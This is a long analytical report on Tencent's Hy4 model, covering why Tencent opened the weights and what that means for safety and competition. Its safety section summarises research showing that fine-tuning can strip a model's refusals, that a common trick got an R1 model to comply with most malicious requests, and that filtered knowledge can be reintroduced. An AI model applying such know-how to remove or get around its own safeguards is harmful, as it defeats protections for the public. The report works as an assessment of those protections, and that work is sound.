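Another user complained that writing was getting worse across the industry. He preferred Claude 3.5 to Claude 5.5 for editing, and Qwen 3.6 to Qwen 3.8 for writing. Tencent's team had noticed something similar and suspected that the cause was what developers train models to do. That would make sense, because a program can check whether code runs or a calculation is right. Developers can therefore easily reward a model for those tasks millions of times, while scoring a paragraph for being pleasant to read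 is much harder.

The tests that place Hy4 near the leading open-weight models mostly cover code, finance, law and office tasks, so they would not show much about how well it writes. A company that wants a model to write to its customers would have to read a few dozen of Hy4's letters itself.

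## Why Tencent opened the weights

Tencent sold Hy4 as a closed model for 16 days in November before giving away the weights. It has not published a full explanation for the change. The reasons it gave in its announcements mostly concern feedback, and outsiders have to infer the rest from what the company did.

### What Tencent has said

Tencent came closest to giving a reason on the download page for the Hy4 preview, where it wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks" and that this approach had made Hy3 substantially better. Tencent described the same approach in its August announcement, saying it releases a preview first, collects feedback from real use and then builds the official version. IT Brief UK reported that Tencent wanted to hear from developers and business users.

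This explains why Tencent would release an unfinished model, but not why it would let people download it. Google often offers early versions of its Gemini models through an API and gets feedback on problems from users without releasing the weights.

In November, Tencent said it was committed to "responsible open-source AI", with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. That describes how Tencent intends to publish models, but not why. In the same announcement, Tencent was clearer about two specialised models it had built with Hy4's help, saying it published HyCell, for data on single cells, and HyPDE, for physical fields, to give researchers tools they could reuse.

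Tencent's executives have talked more about returns. In a statement on the third-quarter results, carried by IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026), Pony Ma, the chairman and chief executive, discussed Hy4's quality, the low cost of Hy4 flash, and the growth of WorkBuddy and cloud revenue. He did not mention open weights. In August, Martin Lau, the president, said Tencent would use its computing power first to build models and then to develop apps, and would rent it out to others last.

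Neither Yao Shunyu nor Dowson Tong (Tang Daosheng), a senior executive vice president, gave a reason for opening weights in the remarks that Zheng and Liao reported from Tencent's cloud conference in June. Yao said that a Chinese organisation working towards human-level AI would need solid technology, useful products and a spirit of exploration. Tong said that AI now wrote most of Tencent's code.

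A developer on Reddit asked whether Tencent would still publish the weights if it had the strongest AI in the world. Tencent's team confirmed only that it was staying with open source for now, so it has promised nothing about later generations.

Tencent made three decisions that need explaining: to publish weights at all, to switch its main language models to Apache 2.0 in July, and to open Hy4, its best model, when it could have opened only flash. A reason that explains one of these decisions well may not explain the others.

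### Users and feedback

Tencent released its first language model late and took even longer to release a competitive one. A company in that position has few outside users to report mistakes, which makes its model harder to improve. If free weights attract developers who would otherwise stay with Qwen or DeepSeek, their feedback should help Tencent build a better model.

Hy3's growth seems to fit this explanation. *Tencent Plans Larger Hy4 Model After Hy3 Usage Jumps 68-Fold* (TechNode, 2026) reported that weekly use after the formal release in July was more than 68 times that of its predecessor. *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局* (黄, 2026) reported that Hy3's daily token use was seven times the preview's, so the predecessor in the 68-fold figure is probably an older Hunyuan model. Hy3 was also among the three most-used models on OpenRouter. But Tencent improved the model in July as well as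 changing the licence, and it was offering Hy3 free in WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy that summer, so the licence may have contributed a lot to the growth or almost nothing.

The best objection is that Tencent's own apps already supply both users and feedback. By May, Hy3 preview was running in 131 of Tencent's internal products. According to the commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) in *WorkBuddy存在感极强*, Lau said on the August earnings call that Tencent fed product use and experts' comments back into training, which helped it find unusual cases and improve the model faster. 卫夕指北 adds that reinforcement learning needs an environment where a model can attempt tasks, and that an office assistant is a good one. When someone in WorkBuddy rejects a chart and asks for another, Tencent can in principle learn from the task, the failed attempt and the correction. Tencent gets feedback from a hospital running Hy4 on its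 own server only if someone writes to the company.

Users also adopted flash before they could download its weights. IT168 reported that on its first day, 16 November, the model processed more than 50 trillion tokens, a record for Hunyuan, and topped OpenRouter's daily ranking.

Still, open weights reach people the apps don't. A bank in Frankfurt that refuses to send documents to Tencent's servers can test a downloaded model on its own computers. The Hunyuan team took nearly 70 questions on Reddit in its first public session with developers, including requests few office workers would make. Some developers wanted a model that fits into 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and others wanted support for llama.cpp, a program for running models on home computers. The team said it was working on llama.cpp support and planned a model of that size.

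Outside developers also build things that Tencent would otherwise have to pay for or do without. In November 2025 the company counted 3,500 derivative models for image generation, video and other uses, according to Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*. Tencent still released such models under its restrictive community licence then, so developers were willing to build on its work before it adopted Apache 2.0.

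Getting feedback is a good reason for Tencent to open its weights in general, and to publish the previews at once. It also fits the July licence change fairly well, because companies can try a model under a standard licence without paying a lawyer to study unfamiliar terms. But it doesn't explain the final Hy4 release well, because Tencent held back those weights during the first weeks after launch, when outside testers tend to find the most faults.

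### Selling what goes with the model

Much of what Tencent sells may be a complement to AI models, meaning that a fall in the price of models raises demand for it, as cheaper petrol raises demand for cars. Tencent earned 68% of its third-quarter revenue from games, social networks and advertising, and it also sells computing power and office software. If a free model leads people to use more AI, and they then buy more of these products, Tencent can profit from Hy4 without charging for the weights.

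The November earnings call supports part of this. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that WorkBuddy's revenue was more than five times the previous quarter's, revenue from cloud access to models more than tripled, and revenue from renting out graphics processors grew by over 30%. An analyst asked whether the cheap flash model would lower the average price of tokens in WorkBuddy. Lau answered that flash was meant to win customers and that stronger models would earn the money.

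WorkBuddy charges for tokens, whereas software companies usually sell subscriptions (东方财富网, *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？*, 2026). Unlike subscribers, its customers pay more when they use it more, and Lau said some users were spending up to 40,000 yuan a month. A model that makes AI useful for more tasks therefore brings in more revenue from existing customers.

But Tencent would get much of this from a closed model too. It can put Hy4 into a game, use it to improve advertisements or offer it in WorkBuddy without publishing the weights. The argument holds only if open weights create demand that a cheap API would not, and Tencent has released no figures that separate the two sources of demand.

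Rival clouds are a bigger problem. Apache 2.0 allows Alibaba to host and sell access to a model that Tencent paid to train. Suppose outside hosts would serve 60% of the demand for an open model. Tencent would keep 40%, so total demand would have to reach 2.5 times its closed-model level for Tencent to sell as many tokens as before. Competition would also push the price down, so demand would have to rise further to bring in the same revenue.

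WorkBuddy gives Tencent some protection against competitors that use Hy4's weights. It connects the model to WeCom, Tencent's messaging app for companies, and can draw on a customer's chats, emails, documents and calendars. A competitor could offer the same model but would have to build those connections itself. Customers who only want an API have less reason to stay with Tencent.

WorkBuddy also gives Tencent a reason to want other companies to publish their weights. Lau said the product had become the largest customer of almost all Chinese open-weight models. 卫夕指北 points out that WorkBuddy's revenue, more than $500 million a year based on the week before the call, is a gross figure. Some of it goes to other developers when WorkBuddy buys access to their models, and Tencent has not said how much. When DeepSeek publishes weights, Tencent can run them on its own machines and avoid that payment.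 Tencent would lose if other developers moved to offering their models only through APIs, though it's hard to believe that DeepSeek or Moonshot would keep publishing weights just because Tencent does.

The cloud argument works for openness in general, but the July licence, Apache 2.0, counts against it. A company that released free weights to bring customers to its own cloud would restrict other hosts, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.8-Max, whereas Apache 2.0 lets anyone host the model. Tencent may have reconsidered by November, when it released flash under its own licence. If that licence limits competing hosts and also covers Hy4, the cloud argument would be a much stronger explanation of the November releases.

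### Competing with free models

When Hy4 came out, developers could already download rival models that were about as good. If two models are similar in quality and price, most developers have reason to prefer the one they can keep, alter and move to another host, so a closed Hy4 would have won few outside developers.

Tencent had seen this as a user of another company's open model. In February 2025 it added DeepSeek's R1 to Yuanbao even though it had its own reasoning model. Baidu had a similar experience. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind closed ones. But in February 2025, weeks after R1 appeared, Baidu announced it would open its next main model, Ernie 4.5, and it published the weights that June.

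A closed model can do very well in China even when good alternatives are free. In 2025, ByteDance kept its strongest Doubao models closed while DeepSeek and others gave theirs away. That December, ByteDance reported that its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, over ten times as many as a year earlier.

ByteDance's total includes use in its own apps, however, and people who open a chatbot on their phone seldom care whether they could download the model behind it. A better test would be how many independent developers chose Doubao over an open model, which can't be determined from the total. Tencent also has popular apps, so it could probably have kept Hy4 closed and still had millions of users. But with a closed model, it would have struggled to win over developers outside those apps, especially abroad, where it has no app as dominant as WeChat is in China.

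Tencent's models attracted users even before their weights were released. WorkBuddy users exhausted their quotas while Hy4 was closed, and flash topped OpenRouter before its weights were out. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models by changing a line of code, so Tencent's own apps are less likely to explain flash's popularity there. But flash was new and very cheap, and Tencent had promised to release more weights. Developers might have behaved differently if they had expected flash to stay closed.

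This reason explains the July change better than the other five. Alibaba and DeepSeek were already using standard permissive licences, so a developer in Seoul, where Tencent's old licence did not apply, could easily choose their models instead. Tencent only had to change one file to remove this disadvantage.

Competition also explains Tencent's decision to open Hy4 better than the other reasons do. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were all releasing the weights of their flagship models. If Tencent had opened only smaller models, developers would have compared them with these flagships. The delay is consistent with this explanation, since Tencent lost little by waiting about as long as Moonshot had.

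### Other people's computers

Serving a popular model takes many processors, and Tencent has had trouble getting enough. Publishing Hy4's weights lets other companies and individuals run the model on their own processors. They can then serve some of the demand, and Tencent can use the capacity it saves for training.

Lau made a similar point in August. He expected phones and computers to do more and more of the work of running models as their processors improved, 黄 reported. Model companies would then share the cost of computing power with the rest of the ecosystem, and returns on models and apps would rise. Lau said Tencent was already preparing for this.

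He also said that devices were not yet powerful, cheap and efficient enough, so for the time being everything ran in the cloud. On a 64-gigabyte Mac mini, flash generates about 17 tokens per second, or 1.5 million a day running nonstop. At that rate, about 34 million of these machines would be needed to generate the 50 trillion tokens that flash processed on its first day. The real number would be lower because most of those tokens were probably input, which a computer processes faster than it generates output. Even so, home computers could not have replaced much of Tencent's data centres in 2026.

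Outside companies with data centres could help sooner, but Tencent did not use them when it needed them most. During the launch rush, it withheld Hy4's weights and expanded its own capacity tenfold instead. In August, management said it could resell some of the computing capacity it had ordered for at least 30% more than it had paid, but would not do so. By November, however, Tencent was allotting more capacity to outside customers, 卫夕指北 reported. Tencent would be unlikely to rent out its own processors if it badly needed others to run its models.

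Tencent mainly lacks computing power for training. Lau told investors on 18 November that the company faced limits on both renting and building computing power, and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer as a result. Outside hosts don't train new models for Tencent, but they could free some of its processors for that work if those processors are suitable. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company could now run its models on a surprisingly small number of Chinese-made chips. If Tencent runs Hy4 mostly on such chips and trains on better ones, moving users to outside hosts would mostly free chips that are poorly suited to training.

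The argument explains the compressed desktop version of flash, and perhaps why Lau is comfortable with openness over the long run. It doesn't help explain the July licence, because people could already run Tencent's models on their own machines. The timing also counts against it as an explanation for Hy4.

### Attracting researchers

Good AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. Many want other researchers to see and use what they make, so a company that publishes its weights may find it easier to hire them. This would have mattered to Tencent in 2026, because Lau credited the Hunyuan team with rebuilding its work from scratch and reaching China's top tier in less than a year.

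The Reddit session offers some support for this. The researchers discussed the kinds of attention they had considered, the parts of training that had worried them and the behaviour they had failed to fix. A closed lab has more reason to keep such details secret. Anyone can see the architecture once the weights are public, so the team revealed little by discussing it. Some questions were about how young people could get into the field.

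Tencent has not said that openness helps it recruit, and the best-known cases do not suggest that it matters much. Yao came from OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, and he joined Tencent seven months before the Apache licence. The authority Tencent gave him could have attracted him more than open weights did. Lin Junyang left Alibaba even though Qwen had been one of the world's most widely used families of open models.

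Tencent would also publish more about its methods if researchers were its main audience. Researchers build their reputations largely on papers that explain a method and the experiments behind it. Hunyuan-Large came with such a paper, but the Hy4 preview's page didn't link to one. Developers can use the weights without knowing how Tencent made them, but another laboratory can learn much less from the weights alone than from weights with a paper.

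Openness in general may help Tencent recruit, as a side effect. But it seems unlikely that using a standard licence in July, or opening the largest model as well as the small ones, made a noticeable difference to recruitment.

### Chinese policy

The Chinese government wants more open AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI Plus" Initiative*, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. One passage calls for supporting open-source communities, sharing models, tools and datasets, and developing open-source projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' achievements.

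Large Chinese companies depend on the government's goodwill, and Tencent more than most, since it needs official approval for each new game it releases in China. If the government favours open models, opening Hy4 is a sensible way to keep that goodwill. The release also lets officials point to another strong Chinese model that people abroad can use.

But the State Council's document encourages open source without requiring any company to publish a model. Alibaba released four closed Qwen Max models after the document came out, between September 2025 and July 2026. If officials objected, they did not stop Alibaba from releasing more. ByteDance was also able to keep its strongest models closed in the months after the document.

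Tencent's own releases and licences also suggest a weak link to government policy. Tencent published Hunyuan-Large nine months before the policy appeared. A month after the policy called for an open-source system that was open to the world, Tencent released HunyuanImage 3.0 under the licence that excluded whole countries. It changed to Apache 2.0 ten months later. The August 2026 announcement of the Hy4 preview does not mention government policy.

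The public text of the policy makes openness safe and respectable for Chinese companies in general, but it does not explain why Tencent changed its licence when it did or why it opened Hy4 in particular. The government may have expressed stronger wishes in private, but outsiders could not know.

### What could make Tencent stop

If Tencent opened the weights mainly because of competition from free models, it would have less reason to do so once it had a clearly better model. Developers would have to come to Tencent because they could not download an equivalent elsewhere, and releasing the weights would help rivals catch up. The developer on Reddit asked about this situation, and the team replied without committing Tencent to anything.

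Meta is the most useful precedent because, like Tencent, it runs enormous social apps and earns most of its money from sources other than AI models. In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them would not undercut its revenue. This is almost exactly the argument about complements. A year later, he cited the risks of more powerful AI and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta's newer model, Muse Ember, is closed.

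Advertising revenue therefore did not keep Meta's best models open. By 2026 Meta was using Muse for a personal assistant that competed with other companies' assistants, so it had a commercial reason to keep the model to itself. Zuckerberg's concern about risk may also have been sincere, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Tencent is moving in a similar direction. It is testing an assistant called Xiaowei inside WeChat. Lau said on the November call that Xiaowei was deliberately weaker than Muse for now but should match it within a year or 18 months. According to 卫夕指北, Xiaowei runs on WeLM, a smaller model from WeChat's own team. In November, Tencent said that all its Hunyuan language models were open, and its list did not include WeLM.

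WorkBuddy creates a more direct conflict. If strong models earn the money, as Lau said, Tencent has a reason to publish flash and keep the next flagship for paying customers. It did something similar in 2024, when it published Hunyuan-Large while Yuanbao ran on a larger closed model. Alibaba followed the same policy with Qwen for most of a year, and OpenAI has published smaller models as gpt-oss without releasing its best ones.

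Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max after keeping the earlier Max models closed, and its newer Qwen 4 Max may be closed again. A company can decide separately for each model, so one closed release is weak evidence that the next will be closed.

Tencent could also become less open while still releasing every model's weights, by restricting hosting companies as Alibaba did or by holding back weights for longer. The delay with Hy4 was only 16 days, but that is already about a quarter of the time between major Hunyuan releases, which have come out about every two months this year. If the delay grew to two months, Tencent would publish each model's weights just as it launched the successor. Outside developers would always be one generation behind, though Tencent could still truthfully say that it opened all its models.

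## What open weights mean for safety

While Hy4 was closed, Tencent could have corrected a dangerous fault or switched the model off for everyone. It gave up that power when it released the weights on 20 November. If someone discovers next year that Hy4 can help with a new kind of attack, Tencent can take down its download pages, but the copies on other people's machines will keep working.

### Safeguards in the service and in the model

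A company that serves a model from its own computers can run every request and answer through a separate filter, keep records of what customers do and ban those who abuse the model. These safeguards are not part of the weights. When someone runs a downloaded copy of Hy4, Tencent never sees the requests and has no account to ban. Other hosting companies can add their own filters, but someone who wants to misuse the model can look for a host that has none, or rent processors and run the model themselves.

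Post-training trains a model to refuse certain requests. This safeguard comes with the weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples made models more likely to answer harmful requests. A hospital that adapts Hy4 to its patient records could weaken the refusals by accident, so it should test them again afterwards. The base version of Hy4 has had no post-training, so it has not been trained to refuse.

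A model can also be safer if its training data lacked dangerous material. Its weights then contain little of that knowledge to extract, and anyone who wants the model to have it must first add it through further training.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer controls them | Only if the host adds them |
| Records of use and account bans | Yes | Only if the host keeps them |
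| Refusals from post-training | Yes, though users sometimes get around them | Retraining can weaken them |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Yes | Yes, until someone teaches it to the model |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | No |

Some protection against misuse comes from the platforms where a model is used, not from the model or the service that hosts it. *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模，价格看齐DeepSeek，昇腾生态已联动* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 智东西, describes a test in which Hy4 operated WeChat on a computer and posted comments by itself. It completed the task, though slowly. A spammer with the weights could try the same thing on thousands of accounts. Tencent could not stop the model, but it could block the accounts because it runs WeChat. Other websites would have to rely on their own defences.

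### What Tencent did for Hy4

The safeguards that Tencent promised at the launch differ between cybersecurity and biology.

According to 智东西, Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training data to defensive material on repairing software flaws and writing proofs of concept. Tencent removed material on exploiting flaws, breaking into systems and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

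A proof of concept shows that a flaw exists, and an exploit uses the flaw to do harm. If an image viewer has a bug, a picture that crashes the viewer is a proof of concept, while a picture that gives a stranger control of the computer is an exploit. Developers need proofs of concept to confirm that a bug is real and to check that their fix works. But an attacker also has to find a bug before exploiting it, so Tencent's "defensive" data covers part of an attacker's work too.

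It is unclear how early in training this filtering began. Pre-training text usually includes articles in which security researchers explain attacks, and finding and removing them among trillions of tokens is a big job. Leaving attack exercises out of the later specialised training is much easier. 智东西's account is consistent with either approach, and whether the safeguard survives retraining depends heavily on which one was used.

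Tencent's discussion of biology mostly describes a test in which its internal experts reviewed records of Hy4 working on open-ended experiment design. Hy4 was clearly behind the leading models on this task. The experts found that it knew basic biology well but had limited ability to turn that knowledge into a plan someone could carry out. Tencent has not found that Hy4 makes it much easier to cause biological or chemical harm.

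*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) presented the limits on cybersecurity data as a precaution against both cyberattacks and harmful biological research, but they can do little to prevent the latter. 智东西 mentions no removal of dangerous biology from the training data, and a test doesn't make a model safer unless the developer acts on the result.

There is also reason to test Hy4 together with other tools. HyCell, the single-cell model that Tencent built with Hy4 and Hyra 2.0, matched the overall performance of the leading model of its kind, even though its 16 million parameters are only about a fourteenth as many. This was computer work, far from growing anything in a laboratory, so it doesn't contradict the experts. But Hy4 can evidently do more biology inside a good research system than alone, and anyone with the weights can build such a system.

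### The safety card

Hy4's system card covers the methods and results of Tencent's safety evaluation, 凤凰网 reported. Tencent said the card continues its practice of publishing safety information with its models.

The August release was less thorough in this respect. The known limitations section on the download page for Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* does not mention any risk of misuse. The preview was as large as the final model and as easy to download, so if Hy4 needed a safety card in November, the preview seems to have needed one just as much in August.

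OpenAI set a useful standard for such cards when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how, before releasing the weights, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger level in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

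That procedure shows how dangerous a downloadable model could become in someone else's hands. Tencent's experts reviewed what Hy4 did, but press accounts of their work and of the card mention no retrained version, no outside testers, and no level of ability at which Tencent would have withheld the weights. These are the first points to check in the card. If Tencent tested only the unmodified model, its reassuring result in biology applies only to that model. A company that sets no limit in advance can also find almost any result acceptable, especially after publicly promising to release the weights, as Tencent did on 4 November.

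A day after the release, a developer on Reddit asked whether Hy4 would refuse to help security engineers, who use some of the same techniques as attackers when they investigate a break-in or analyse malware. Tencent's team answered that, by its own assessment, Hy4 was very strong at finding vulnerabilities and relatively weak at exploiting them. Replying to another user, the team acknowledged that the model still had to get better at accepting legitimate security requests.

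Fewer refusals would only partly solve the engineers' problem, because Hy4 may still be bad at reverse engineering, which Tencent removed from the training. People who analyse malware depend on reverse engineering because they usually have only the finished program.

Effective filtering would explain why the model is better at finding flaws than exploiting them. But exploiting a flaw is often harder than finding it, so an unfiltered model might show the same pattern. Tencent could test whether the filtering caused the difference by training two small models, one with the offensive security material and one without, and comparing them.

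### Whether missing knowledge stays missing

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known experiment on this question, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material that could help with biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to decide which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on other subjects.

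The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that other researchers had added after pre-training lasted less than a tenth as long. This makes sense because a model trained to withhold knowledge still contains it, while a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

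But filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when it was in the prompt. An agent that searches the internet, as Hy4 is meant to do, can fetch a document that its developer removed from the training data.

Hy4 is also more than a hundred times larger than those models. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied the effect of size in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, and this became more effective as the models grew. In medicine, their largest filtered model was about as weak as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. That model was still far smaller than Hy4, but the trend is encouraging for the use of filtering in large models.

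Neither result carries over easily to Tencent's safeguard. Both come from pre-training, and Tencent may have filtered only the later stages of training. Both also concern subjects that depend heavily on particular facts, whereas hacking depends more on general programming skill, and Tencent trained Hy4 heavily on programming. A model that understands how a program manages its memory and can find errors in it already has much of what an attacker needs. To stop it from learning the rest, Tencent would have to make it a worse programmer, which would make it much less useful to most customers.

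So the filtering probably makes Hy4 less useful to an attacker who just downloads it and asks for help, but it may do little against a well-funded group willing to train the model further. Training a 770-billion-parameter model is expensive, but a group could start with the smaller Hy4 flash. 智东西 describes the cybersecurity filtering for the flagship. Flash learned partly from Hy4's solutions, so it probably picked up some of the same strengths and gaps.

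### The case for releasing the weights

Defenders benefit from a model they can run themselves. After a breach, a bank's engineers can use Hy4 to examine the bank's code and records without sending them to another company. If Hy4 refuses too often, they can fine-tune it on their own work. A small security firm can use the same model as a large one, and no API provider can suspend its account because an automatic filter wrongly flagged malware analysis as an attack.

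Hy4's strengths also favour defenders somewhat. A developer who finds a flaw in her own software can fix it without writing an exploit, whereas an attacker needs one. But an attacker can use Hy4 to find the flaw and then write the exploit by hand or with another model. Fixes also take time to reach users, and a dental practice may run the old version for years after the developer has fixed the flaw.

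Researchers benefit too, because they can study a model's internal calculations and repeat a test on the same version years later. They could also test a retrained Hy4, which is the most important test of its safety, without Tencent's permission. But they can only do this after the release, when a bad result can no longer affect the decision to publish the weights.

Supporters of the release can also point out that Hy4 added little to what people could already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 were available before it, and Kimi is much better at command-line work. Some of the relevant cybersecurity skill also predated Hy4. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, tests whether an agent can produce a proof of concept from the description of a known flaw. In August, a Chinese system called DoGNAVY passed 90.8% of the tasks, ranking third in the world and first among open-source entries, according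 to IT之家's *国际 AI 安全榜单 CyberGym 今日放榜* (2026).

However, that score measures a model and its tools together, and an agent that knows what to look for has an easier job than one searching for unknown flaws. General rankings are also inconclusive. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so Hy4 could be the better hacker despite being worse on the command line. Measuring how much Hy4 adds would require comparing all these models on the same attacks, preferably after retraining them.

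### The case against

A developer can't take back open weights after releasing them, and no one knows everything a model can do on the day it comes out. Better agent software can make the same weights more capable a year later. A good research system, for example, improved Hy4's performance in biology. The developer of a closed model can respond to newly discovered capabilities by adding a filter. Tencent can still add one to its own API, but people who want to misuse Hy4 would avoid it by running the weights elsewhere.

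Opponents also object to comparing each new model only with those already public, because every release can then look harmless while the dangerous capabilities available to the public keep growing. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable at some dangerous task than the last. After ten releases, the freely available level is 63% higher, though no single release raised it by more than 5%. Chinese companies are publishing flagships within weeks of each other in 2026, so together they can reach ten releases quickly.

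A fixed limit would solve this. A company could decide in advance not to publish any model that enables an untrained person to carry out a certain kind of attack, whatever its competitors have released. This restraint would make a real difference if the company's model would be the first to cross the limit, because no equally dangerous model would be public until a second company published one. Restraint achieves little for an ordinary model in the middle of the field if another company publishes an equally dangerous one the following month.

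Hardware requirements slow down few serious attackers. The cost of renting a server for Hy4 would deter a casual attacker, but not a criminal gang that earns millions from ransom payments. The compressed version of flash runs on a desktop computer. Licences deter them even less, since Apache 2.0 doesn't ban harmful uses and criminals would ignore a ban anyway.

On present evidence, Hy4's release looks defensible. The model is well behind the best closed ones, similar weights were already public, and Tencent took at least one step that makes misuse harder. The case for the release is weakest on hacking and biology, where all the reassuring findings come from Tencent. An outside laboratory's test of a retrained model could strengthen or weaken that case.

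### What rivals publish, and what China requires

Tencent's competitors have also begun to treat hacking as a particular risk of open weights. Moonshot cut back on hacking data, which resembles Tencent's filtering, but Z.ai took a different precaution by delaying the release of GLM-5.3. The delay gives defenders time to use the model first, at some disadvantage to the developer, but the model's full hacking ability eventually becomes public. Tencent's own delay with Hy4 hardly counts as a safety precaution, because the company didn't cite safety as the reason and had already released the preview's weights.

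DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 with its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo and colleagues, 2025). The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better with the filters it uses in its service. People who download the model get it without those filters, and DeepSeek was unusually frank in acknowledging that they could also fine-tune away its built-in protection.

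CAISI, an American government centre for AI standards, was harsher that same month. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, so it has an interest in the comparison. The figures also measure refusals, which matter less once anyone can retrain the model.

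In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of small open-weight models that check requests and answers for harmful content. Tencent's filtering can't replace these checks. A company hosting Qwen or Hy4 can run one of the guard models alongside the main model to regain some of the protection of a closed service. This helps honest hosts whose customers might misuse the model, but a host that wants to misuse it will leave the guard model out.

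Chinese law also focuses on services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that research or develop the technology without offering it to that public. Companies covered by the rules must stop illegal output, act against users who break the law, keep records and report such cases to the authorities. If their services can influence public opinion, they also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Tencent must follow these rules when it runs Hy4 in Yuanbao, but the rules don't cover a company in Munich that runs the weights for German customers.

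In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which deals more directly with models that others build on. It warns that a flaw in a base model can pass to everything developers make from it. The framework is guidance and does not set a level of danger at which companies must keep their weights private.

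## Whether Tencent can hold its ground

Chinese rules leave Tencent free to publish its weights or keep them private, so what it does next will depend largely on how its AI business fares. CNA's *China's AI race is heating up. Can Tencent hold its ground?* (2026) appeared on 4 November, about 40 minutes before Tencent announced Hy4, so it covers the company and does not assess the model. According to its summary, rivals and start-ups are putting pressure on Tencent, but WeChat and the games business could still give it an edge.

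Doubts about Tencent had been around for months. In July, Bloomberg described WeChat's assistant Xiaowei as Tencent's attempt to counter the view that it had fallen behind in AI. Pony Ma partly agreed with that view, and during the summer he compared the company's AI business to a leaking boat, according to a Bloomberg report from 29 October. Dowson Tong defended the company when 凤凰网 asked him in June whether it had been slow. He said that such a varied company could hardly lead in every field, and that it had reacted fastest to the craze for AI agents early in the year.

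Tencent can become more competitive among office workers while becoming less so among consumers or developers, and it has to spend money on all three groups. The table gives the latest figures that allow some comparison with ByteDance, its main rival for users.

| | Tencent | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of the office assistant | Over 10 million | Over 8 million |
| Annual revenue of the office assistant at its recent pace | Over $500 million | Over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), business customers only |
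| Tokens per day | Over 100 trillion in WorkBuddy, November 2026 | Over 50 trillion for all Doubao models, December 2025 |
| Capital spending | 166.2 billion yuan, January to September 2026 | About 160 billion yuan planned for 2026, as of December 2025 |

The row on tokens is the least useful because the figures are a year apart and ByteDance's had grown tenfold the year before. Tencent believes WorkBuddy is now the largest AI application in China by this measure.

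### Developers

Hy4 flash processed 50 trillion tokens on its first day, but that is weak evidence that outside developers are using it. WorkBuddy alone uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day, spread over many companies' models. If Tencent had moved half of that work to flash, flash would have reached 50 trillion without any outside customers. 凤凰网 reported that the Hy4 models together had passed 100 trillion tokens in a day by early December, which is still no more than WorkBuddy uses.

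Token totals also grow quickly when agents do the work. In the long programming job used earlier to compare prices, the model writes only 200,000 of the 11.2 million tokens. It reads the rest, which is mostly text it has already seen. An agent that needs twice as many steps to do the same job would roughly double the total without doing any more for its user.

Flash's first place in OpenRouter's daily ranking is better evidence, and Flash is Tencent's second popular model in a row there, after Hy3. But developers can drop a cheap new model as easily as they adopted it. A one-day ranking also doesn't measure market share, and OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic.

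Tencent may gain more downloads from its next small model than from Hy4. It told developers on Reddit that it was planning a Hy4-mini. Alibaba has for years offered small versions of Qwen to people with ordinary computers, the users most likely to care about open weights. Tencent has had no small language model in the Hy3 or Hy4 generation, so it is starting late with these users.

### Office workers

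WorkBuddy has become Tencent's most successful AI product. It came out of Tencent Cloud's developer tools group, which barely survived cost cutting around 2022, according to 财新's *腾讯为AI智能体打通多款产品 WorkBuddy的Token消耗超越元宝* (2026). By October 2026 WorkBuddy was using more tokens than Yuanbao, the chatbot Tencent had promoted much more heavily.

Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March. Visits to its website rose from about 8 million in the month after launch to 20.97 million in June, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported. By November, WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, and 60 of China's 100 largest companies were customers of its business version. The number of customers doesn't show how much those companies depend on WorkBuddy, because a company counts as a customer whether ten of its employees use the product or ten thousand.

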